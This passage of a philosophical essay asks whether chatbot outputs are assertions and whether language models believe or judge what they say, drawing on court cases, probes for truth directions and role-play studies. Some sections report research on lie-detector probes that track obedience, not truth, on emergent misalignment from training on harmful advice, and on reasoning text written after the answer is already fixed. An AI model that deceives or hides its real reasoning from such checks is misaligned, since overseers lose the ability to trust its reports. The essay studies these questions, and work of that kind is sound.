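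Williams and Bayne answer by asking when a child begins to assert. A toddler who is asked "What did you do today?" may reply "Zoo!" She has a hazy idea of what a zoo is, perhaps no idea of what her parent believes, and no reputation to protect. She doesn't seem to be doing quite what her older brother does when he asserts something, but she does seem to be doing something similar. Williams and Bayne call this *proto-assertion* and compare it with a baby's first few steps. (Barker uses the term differently.) They think chatbots are also proto-asserters, though with a different mixture of abilities.

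On this view, the four objections show only that chatbots partly have some features of speakers. A blind person can partly grasp the concept of red by knowing what follows from calling something red, and a model trained on text might partly grasp the concept of a bridge in a similar way. Williams and Bayne found that models' reasoning about other minds broke down easily in studies up to 2024, but children under three may not be able to reason about other minds either. Users can also correct a chatbot, as a parent can correct a child who calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur.

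Green and the philosopher Jan Michel had denied that speech acts come in degrees, finding it hard to see how something could be partly a promise or a bet. The toddler is a good counterexample to the idea that the ability to assert must arrive all at once. But even if a speaker has only partly acquired that ability, each utterance could still be either an assertion or not one.

Williams and Bayne's approach of adding up partial features works only if none of them is essential. An unsigned contract, for example, doesn't become partly binding because all its clauses are in place. If Butlin and Viebahn are right that openness to sanction is what makes something an assertion, fluency, flexibility and partial understanding can't make up for its absence. To show that no single feature is decisive, Williams and Bayne suggest that we would be less sure that a thermometer asserted nothing if it could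 also defend its readings, switch between kinds of speech and understand its outputs to some extent. This is plausible, but it may be because we would start to suspect that such a machine had interests.

### Does asserting require respect?

In *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, Almotahari (2025) argues on moral grounds that current models cannot assert. He starts from Grice's idea that conversation is a cooperative activity. A cooperative speaker has *discursive respect*, his term for a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's conversational goal when deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. The clerk has it if she tells the driver about the ferry as well as the bridge because she realises that he wants to get home. His argument runs roughly as follows.

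1. A cooperative speaker has discursive respect for her partner.
2. Anyone who has such respect is owed it in return, because taking the benefit and giving nothing back would be free riding.
3. People don't owe current language models this respect.
4. So current models don't have it, and are not cooperative speakers.
5. To assert is to be able to pass on knowledge as speakers do in the best cases, and this requires the ability to cooperate.
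6. So current models can't assert.

Boaz Miller and Ori Freiman ask why an airport announcement should count as an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same words over the same loudspeaker, since passengers learn from both in the same way. Almotahari answers that they don't learn in the same way. Passengers who trust an employee rely on someone who has committed to getting things right for them, but a computer may be more like a reliable clock, which people can get information from without being told anything.

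Step 2 is open to doubt, because free riding wrongs someone only if someone loses by it. A chatbot might reliably weigh the driver's goal when selecting a reply but be unable to gain or lose anything from the driver's respect. Almotahari could say that selecting a reply is not *deliberating*, so weighing the driver's goal this way is not respect. But then the argument depends on whether models deliberate, and what people owe models no longer supports the conclusion independently.

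Step 5 also seems too strong for assertion in general. Pagin's boastful young psychopath may be unable to care about anyone else's conversational goals, yet if he tells a driver that the bridge is closed, he has surely asserted it, and the driver may come to know it. Almotahari acknowledges that his use of "assertion" is partly a choice of terminology, and that others use the word for a wider range of speech. His argument may show that a chatbot can't give its word as a friend can, but it doesn't show that a chatbot's outputs aren't assertions in the wider sense.

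### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if a speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models lack such intentions. If they are right, the outputs of language models aren't assertions, because an assertion must mean something.

In one of their examples, Sita looks up and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Most people would say her statement is false, even though her hearers naturally take her to mean the equipment. What "bat" means here depends on what she intends. The same goes for "she" in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", which could refer to either woman. Something must also determine which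 bridge "The bridge is closed" is about, and whether it concerns a road or a card game.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that conventions give words their meanings, but the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English. If a model has no such intentions, they conclude, there is no fact about what its output means. They accept that people can still use the outputs to gain true beliefs, and even knowledge.

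Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, similarly holds that chatbots' outputs are literally meaningless but have meaning within a game of make-believe in which users treat the chatbot as a speaker. Williams and Bayne object that this view treats chatbots like calculators and ignores real differences in what the systems can do.

In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton answers the charge that LLM outputs are meaningless by pointing out that other things, such as maps and written inscriptions, have content without having intentions. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" with no wish to tell anybody anything, a passer-by can still take the note as information about the weather. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the passer-by only treats the note *as if* it meant something. But most people would say that the note is false if the sun is shining. Green's mumbling sleepwalker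 also suggests that intentions may matter for asserting but not be needed for meaning.

The driver's question also helps settle what the reply is about. He asked about the bridge at Marsh Lane, so if the reply is about anything, it is about that bridge. Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow for this when they set aside outputs that "piggy-back" on a user's prompt, but most chatbot replies answer a prompt. Some ambiguities will remain. If a model outputs "A bat is stuck in the window" without any context, there may be no fact about which kind of bat is meant. But if it goes on to explain how to release the animal unharmed, the continuation favours one reading. Such ambiguity makes some outputs indeterminate, but it does not make all of them meaningless.

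### Speaking for somebody else

If a chatbot isn't making a claim itself, its output may still be a *proxy assertion*, in which one party asserts something through the words of another party or a machine. The philosopher Philip Nickel, whose work Williams and Bayne discuss, imagined a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour. He is responsible for what she says there. Nickel held that responsibility for artificial speech likewise lies with people or companies, or with nobody.

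Who is answerable for "The bridge is closed" then depends on how the sentence reached the driver:

- If the highways authority runs the chatbot on its website and stands behind its answers, the authority has told him that the bridge is closed.
- If a colleague copies the sentence from a chatbot into a message of her own, she has told him.
- If he asks a general-purpose chatbot whose developer has never undertaken to stand behind particular answers, there may be no one who has told him.

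Green and Michel describe a case of the first sort, in which a police department issues traffic fines through an AI system and implicitly endorses whatever the system outputs. Such outputs are easier to accept as assertions on Brandom's theory than on Grice's. If nobody at the highways authority has thought about Marsh Lane today, then no official intended the driver to believe that the bridge is closed, and on Grice's account it is hard to see who asserted it. Brandom's theory avoids this difficulty because an organisation could commit itself in advance to a whole class of statements.

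In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

Williams and Bayne raise two objections to treating chatbot outputs in general as proxy assertions. First, in ordinary conversations with a chatbot, nobody is a clear candidate for the role of Nickel's father. Second, following Butlin and Viebahn, they distinguish two kinds of proxy. Someone who reads out a prepared statement is only a channel, while a spokesperson who is free to choose her words makes her own assertions about what her employer thinks, and people can blame her for misrepresenting it.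 A chatbot composes its replies, so it is more than a channel, but treating it as a spokesperson would require it to have the abilities that are in dispute.

The second objection doesn't rule out proxy assertion, because the authority can be committed to a reply even if it didn't write it and has no spokesperson. If the authority signs a batch of blank closure notices and lets a machine fill in the names of the bridges, the notices are its claims because it accepted responsibility for them beforehand, even though nobody chose the names. The first objection does stand, and it limits proxy assertion to cases where somebody has accepted that responsibility or the law imposes it.

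### What courts have decided

*Walters v. OpenAI* began when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights organisation. The output falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzling the organisation's money. Walters, who had nothing to do with the lawsuit, sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a state court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as stating facts about Walters, because ChatGPT had warned that it couldn't open the linked document, OpenAI had warned users about errors, and the journalist soon established that the story was false. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault in the way defamation law requires, or that he had any damages he could recover.

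The regional court in Hamburg reached a different result in September 2025. The chatbot Grok had posted on X that Campact, a campaigning association, received money from taxpayers, which Campact denied. The court issued an interim order forbidding Grok's developer, xAI, to spread the claim. The two decisions conflict less directly than their outcomes suggest, because the Hamburg order was not a final judgment and Grok's post was public, whereas ChatGPT had produced its summary for one sceptical journalist.

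Neither court needed to decide whether a machine can assert anything. Liability for defamation depends on how readers would understand the words, who is responsible for publishing them and whether that party was at fault. An output could be defamatory even if no one had asserted it in any philosophical sense, and classifying it as an assertion would not by itself make the company liable.

But the Georgia court's reasoning about warnings does bear on force. The court treated warnings somewhat like a theatre stage, where the audience knows not to take an actor's shout as a real alarm. The comparison is limited because people who ask a chatbot about a bridge want facts about it, whereas theatre audiences don't rely on actors to find out whether the building is on fire. A standing notice that replies may contain errors can't turn all of them into fiction, just as a clerk who puts up a sign saying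 she is sometimes wrong still makes claims.

### Certificates for high-stakes claims

In *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, Jülich (2026) proposes that where health, liberty, legal status or public debate is at stake, an AI system may assert or deny a claim only if it can supply a *certificate*, a record of its grounds that members of the public can inspect and challenge. Otherwise it must return "Undetermined" and give a reason. The idea comes from the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematician may assert something only if she can produce a construction that proves it.

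Suppose an emergency service runs a chatbot under this rule as a river rises. The chatbot may output that the Marsh Lane bridge is closed if it can attach this morning's closure order and a record of how it matched the order to the bridge. If its latest record is three days old, it must return "Undetermined", however probable the closure is. Jülich accepts that probability estimates can contribute to a certificate, but not that a high estimate is enough by itself. The chatbot's entitlement to say the bridge is closed also depends on the current public record, so a later order reopening the bridge would end that entitlement.

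He argues that "Undetermined" must be one of the possible answers. If a system had to answer yes or no to every question within its declared range, and never answered without a sound certificate, running it would settle every such question. A system that can't settle them all must therefore either leave some undetermined or issue verdicts without grounds.

The rule would make the outputs safer to rely on, but only if someone inspects the certificates and the records behind them are accurate. A forged closure order could still lead to a well-certified falsehood. The rule also has a drawback, because a driver trying to escape a flood may be better off with "probably closed" than with "Undetermined".

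Certifying an AI system would not by itself turn its outputs into assertions, just as an inspection certificate makes a flood gauge more trustworthy without turning its readings into claims. A certificate supplies something like Brandom's entitlement, but not a party who is committed to the claim. It also doesn't give the system interests that Butlin and Viebahn's sanctions could affect, or the kind of intentions that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require.

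Strictly, Jülich's statuses also apply to whether a claim has adequate support under the declared standard, not to whether it is true. This recalls Pagin's clerk, who announced that she was committed to the bridge being closed. "There is adequate support for saying that the bridge is closed" could be true while cars are crossing it, and the driver wants to know whether the bridge is closed. But certificates would make it more reasonable for the emergency service to stand behind what its chatbot outputs. If the service does so, it has told the driver that the bridge is closed, and he can complain to the service if it was open.

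## Do AI systems believe what they say?

The emergency service can stand behind its chatbot's reply whether or not the chatbot itself takes the bridge to be closed. To find out whether it does, we have to look inside the model, which might contain any of three things:

- a state that *represents* the bridge as closed;
- a *mark* that sorts contents like this one into true and false;
- a state that *works as a belief* by guiding the model's answers, inferences and actions.

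The earlier example of the clerk's filing cabinet shows how representing something, marking it as true and believing it differ. A card that reads "The bridge is closed" represents a closure, and the stamp "TRUE" marks the card as true. But the cabinet does something like believing only because the depot routes its lorries by the stamped cards. Finding the card doesn't establish that anyone relies on it, since a planner would also need a card just to suppose that the bridge is closed. Finding a stamp on it isn't enough either, because the depot might ignore the stamps.

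### How a probe reads a truth direction

A language model turns each word or piece of a word in a sentence into a long list of numbers, called an *activation*, and revises the list in a series of steps called layers. A *probe* is a small separate program that uses an activation alone to estimate something about the sentence, such as whether it is true.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built probes for the LLaMA-2 family of models. They fed the models simple statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and recorded the activation at the end of each one. One of their methods takes the average activation for true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average for false ones, μ⁻:

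θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The result, θ, is the *truth direction*. For a new activation x, the probe computes σ(θ · x), where θ · x measures how far x lies along the truth direction and σ converts this to a number between 0 and 1. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (1, 0) for true statements and (−1, 0) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0). A new statement with the activation (0.9, 5) gets 2 × 0.9 + 0 × 5 = 1.8, which σ converts to about 0.86, so the probe classifies it as true. The 5 might record that the sentence is about rivers, but it doesn't affect the result because the second number in θ is 0.

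Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated clearly in language models' activations, and that probes trained on one set of statements also worked on others. The larger models had a more general truth direction. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for "larger than" statements was opposite to the one for "smaller than" statements, but in the 70-billion-parameter model the two directions were the same. Marks and Tegmark could also make a model treat false statements as true, or true ones as false, by altering its activations.

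Negated statements help distinguish a probe that detects truth from one that detects only how probable a sentence is. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. Truth and probability had a correlation of −0.63 among negated statements about cities, so a probe that also works on these can't be measuring only probability.

This is good evidence that models have something like the clerk's stamp, but the models were reading statements that other people had written. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, describe one way such a stamp could arise from predicting text. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model can better predict what comes next by tracking whether the text has been accurate so far. A very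 small model that they trained on such text first memorised individual facts, and only much later learned to separate true from false. A stamp that arose this way would begin as a forecast about the text. It could still come to work as a belief, but to show that it had, we would need evidence of what the model does with it.

### Conditions for calling a state a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to varying degrees.

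- *Accuracy*: the probe's readings are mostly right about things the model should know.
- *Coherence*: if "the bridge is closed" reads as true, "the bridge is not closed" reads as false, and rewording a sentence doesn't change the reading.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state works for bridges, cities and sums.
- *Use*: the model draws on the state, as one would draw on a belief, to determine its output.

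A probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that it tracks truth, because other properties coincide with truth in any practical set of test sentences. One is being both true and easy to check online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested a probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences with "not". Coherence isn't enough either, since what most Westerners believe may be about as coherent as the truth.

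Researchers can test whether a model uses an internal state that tracks truth by altering the state and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella out in the rain. If we push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and it then recommends a newspaper, it was probably relying on that state. Marks and Tegmark's alterations are evidence of use, but mostly in the narrow task of labelling statements as true or false. They offer little evidence that a model relies on the state in other tasks, such as giving advice.

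Some sceptics say that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of a process with the means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet we often form true beliefs because they help us reproduce. The reply seems correct, though it shows only that models *could* have beliefs.

Use is the most important condition here, because it is close to a functional account of judgement. Uniformity matters less. It makes beliefs easier for researchers to find, but a mind could store its beliefs about bridges and sums in different forms.

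### When a model plays a part

An actor can say that a bridge is closed without believing it. If a truth direction marks what a model accepts, it should not change much when the model is only playing a part.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical figures, such as Darwin. They wrote false statements that each figure would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light. They set the average false statement at 0 on the probe's scale and the average true one at 1, and measured how far training moved the figures' false beliefs towards "true". They also had the model assert a false claim, challenged the model ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."), and asked it other questions whose answers depended on the claim.

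For comparison, they used a model with *emergent misalignment*, meaning that training on a narrow set of harmful examples (bad medical advice) had made it behave badly in many other areas. The table gives their results for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
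| Harmful advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because its shift of 0.28 is for different falsehoods, statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people behind them.

A model that had only learned to answer in character was thus like an actor. It stated Darwin's opinions fluently, but the probe's readings hardly changed, and it usually abandoned the opinions when challenged. The deeper training had more effect on which opinions the model maintained when challenged than on the probe's readings.

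The probe is an imperfect measure of acceptance, though. After the lighter training, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, only 0.05 higher than before, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above ordinary falsehoods. The probe may respond partly to how plausible a statement sounds, as Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the statements it scored were also on the user's side of the conversation, so for those it measured how the model registered someone else's words.

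von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, used the models' own words instead. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, which answered factual questions either as a helpful assistant or as a character such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tested eight earlier probes for truth, lying or deception. Their measure is the chance that a probe ranks a true answer above a false one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

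Most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But all the false answers, and none of the true ones, came after an instruction to play a character, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same instruction, several probes did much worse. One that reads the model's activation as the model answers "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

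Some of these probes seem to have been tracking obedience rather than truth. In one test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. Nearly all the earlier probes gave a higher score to "[11]", which is wrong but follows the instruction, than to "(13)", which is correct but breaks it. A new probe, trained on examples where truth and obedience conflict, scored 0.98 with the characters and made no errors on the obedience test. So the model does keep track of the ordinary facts while playing a flat-earther. But nobody altered the internal state that the probe reads to see whether the model was using it, and von Klinski and colleagues expect that there are more such confusions to find. They also cite Schouten and colleagues, who show that a model's internal representations of truth depend on context, and Lampinen and colleagues, who show that these representations can change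 greatly during a conversation.

Supposition would be a harder test than role-play. If a planner asks a model to suppose that the bridge is closed, the model should reason from that content while still marking it as false. A probe that detects this mark would correctly show that the model doesn't accept the supposition, but one that detects whatever the model is reasoning from would wrongly classify the supposition as a belief.

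### "The bridge is closed, but I don't believe it is"

A clerk can't sensibly say "The bridge is closed, but I don't believe it," although her statement would be true if the bridge were closed and she didn't believe it. Philosophers call this oddity *Moore's paradox*, after the British philosopher G. E. Moore, who noticed it. The usual explanation is that she presents herself as believing the first half by asserting it, and then denies that she believes it.

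*Assertion and Belief*, a study from October 2026, tests whether models recognise this. The researchers gave 200 such sentences to 12 models (eleven from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5) and asked whether what a speaker called Robin had said made sense. Overall, the models accepted Moore's sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. But when Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding the second half as her own comment, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points in models that reasoned in text before answering, and by 40 in those that didn't. So the models were responding to more than familiar wording.

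The researchers then asked each model two questions about 12 situations: how likely Robin was to say the sentence in each one, and which situations she might be in if she had said it. Someone who interprets Robin by thinking about what a speaker would say should give matching answers, but most of the models didn't. For example, Robin might have good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but be unable to believe it. Many models rated her as unlikely to say "It's safe, but I don't believe it" in that situation, yet named the situation as a likely explanation when she did say it. Reasoning in text made such mismatches more common. The Qwen models and Haiku mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. The researchers conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

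That conclusion is plausible for these models, but the study used artificial English sentences and mostly fairly small models, and the reasoning texts may not show how the models reached their answers. The study also doesn't show that models lack beliefs. All the questions were about Robin's beliefs, and a person with plenty of beliefs of her own could still fail to apply a consistent theory of Robin. The study does undermine the argument that because a model can tell that Moore's sentence is odd, it must grasp what it is to stand behind a claim.

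### Settling on an answer before giving it

If the driver makes up his mind before he speaks, his judgement comes before his assertion. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, looked for something similar in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model. In most of their tasks, the model had to work out in five lines whether the sum of four numbers was even, and give its verdict only at the end. At each step before the verdict, the researchers calculated how probable the model made each possible answer:

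δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If δ is 0, the two answers are equally probable, and if it is 2, "yes" has a probability of about 88%. The researchers counted the model as committed from the first point where δ favoured its final answer by at least 2 and after which δ never favoured the other answer.

On average, this happened 17 to 31 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) before the verdict appeared. In one group of 64 tasks, which asked whether one sum was larger than another, the model was right 84% of the time, but its preference just before the verdict always matched the answer it gave. For eight of its wrong answers, that preference had also settled early. So δ tracks the model's upcoming output rather than the truth.

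The result is less like a judgement than the word "commit" suggests, since an actor about to shout "Fire!" has also settled on his next line without judging that there is a fire. The measure also depends on which wordings count as "yes" and "no", and researchers can find the moment of commitment only by looking back from the finished answer. The gap between commitment and the stated answer was shorter in a stricter version of the experiment, and altering activations rarely changed the answer. Zhang and colleagues deny that they have measured belief in general. But the experiment shows that a model can keep writing out its working after its answer has become stable.

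### What an internal state is for

All these experiments assume that a model's states can be about bridges, and not just about the word "bridge". In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask how this is possible if the model has only received text. Someone who knew no Chinese and had only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could keep looking up words without finding out what any of them stood for.

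Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal to history, as Millikan does in her account of proper functions. Training could give a model's internal states functions, as natural selection did for prairie dogs' alarm calls. If people rate a model's replies partly by whether they fit the facts, training will tend to preserve states that carry information about those facts, and those states will have the function of carrying it. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human ratings can connect a model to the world in this way, even without a camera or a body. They don't claim that such a model understands anything or has any idea of truth.

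*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a conference abstract from 2026, objects that AI systems are artefacts, so their functions may come from what people use them for now. If a company uses a chatbot to answer questions about roads, then answering them is its function, even if its training only rewarded it for predicting text. Any internal part that helps by carrying information about road closures has the function of carrying that information, even if no engineer knows the part exists. Similarly, the abstract argues that the tiny mineral plates in Roman concrete had the function of resisting cracking in seawater, though the Romans knew nothing about them. Researchers who study a model's internal states usually want to know why it succeeds or fails at its present task, and its history may not explain this.

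This is a good objection if the aim is to diagnose faults, but it makes a model's states depend on its users, as the clerk's drawing depended on her. If a novelist and a highways authority use identical copies of a model, the same internal state might have different functions in the two copies. That is acceptable for a tool but would be strange for a belief, since the driver's belief that the bridge is closed doesn't depend on what anybody uses him for. Both accounts are also mainly about what gives a state its *content*. A state whose function is to carry information about closures could still be active when the model writes a story about a closure.

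### Handling reasons without being responsible

Brandom denied that a parrot which reports the weather asserts anything, because it can't tell what supports its remark or what follows from it, but a chatbot often can. "Sapience without Sentience", an essay by the philosopher Ryan Simonelli, builds on this. It starts from the view that having a concept means mastering the inferences that involve it. To understand what it is for a bridge to be closed, for example, one must know that a closure order supports the claim, that lorries will need another road, and that traffic on the bridge counts against it. People express such connections in text, so a system could in principle master them by learning from text alone. It would then understand its claims even if it felt nothing. If judging is taking a position among such reasons, a model that handled them well enough could judge.

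Unlike a human speaker, an AI model arguably bears no responsibility for its claims. A chatbot can defend or withdraw a claim, but it may have no record of that claim in its next conversation, and Butlin and Viebahn doubt that losing credibility is bad for it. So a model may be able to identify correct responses in the practice of giving reasons without being a participant in that practice.

Simonelli's argument concerns the half of Brandom's theory about which claims support which, while this reply concerns the half about who answers for them. If judging requires both, handling reasons well isn't enough. But the reply counts less against judgement than against assertion, because the castaway who finds her rope bridge cut still seems to judge that it won't hold, though she answers to nobody. Anyone who uses the reply to show that models can't judge therefore has to say the same about her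 or point to some other difference between them, perhaps that a mistake about the bridge could kill her.

It is also unclear whether current models handle reasons well enough. Models that played historical characters often asserted a claim and then failed to reason from it, which is appropriate for an actor but not for a believer. The same models were much more consistent about ordinary facts.

### Reasoning in text before answering

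Many recent systems write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose one of them produces this text before replying to the driver:

"Suppose the bridge is closed. Then no bus can have crossed since noon. But a bus crossed at two. So the bridge is open."

A novelist could write all four sentences without judging anything, even though the first looks like a supposition and the last like a judgement. The accounts of judgement differ on what else the system would need in order to judge.

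- For Hume, the last thought would have to *feel* different from the first, and the text can't tell us whether it does. Brentano requires a basic act of acknowledging, and he gives no way of detecting one in a machine. A truth direction wouldn't satisfy him, since it might only be one more feature that the system registers.
- On Shah and Velleman's account, the last sentence is a judgement if the system produced it in an attempt to get the truth right. Training that rewards correct answers might give a system this aim, and training that rewards pleasing ones would not.
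- A Spinozan would expect the system to accept "the bridge is closed" as soon as it represents it, and to reject it only three sentences later. If so, interrupting the reasoning after the first sentence should leave the system treating the bridge as closed.
- Dummett took judgement to be assertion turned inward. Reasoning text that nobody else reads looks like a literal example, but only if the system can already make assertions outwardly. On Brandom's theory, nobody keeps score of the hidden text, so at most the final answer counts.

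A functional account gives the most testable answer, because it depends on what the rest of the system does with each sentence. We could change "at two" to "at eleven", so that the bus no longer counts against the closure, and let the system continue. If it still answers that the bridge is open, it wasn't relying on the sentence about the bus. Zhang and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model may keep writing steps after its answer is fixed, and that these steps make no difference to the answer. They would be closer to idle thought, even if they look like an argument, and whatever works as the judgement would be in the activations rather than the text.

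If the answer does change, the system was using the sentence as a premise, but perhaps only for this reply. A driver who believes the bridge is open will plan his route over it, tell a colleague it is open, and be surprised to find a barrier. Likewise, a system that has judged the bridge open should send its next lorry that way, give the same answer when the question is worded differently, and change its plans if a closure order arrives.
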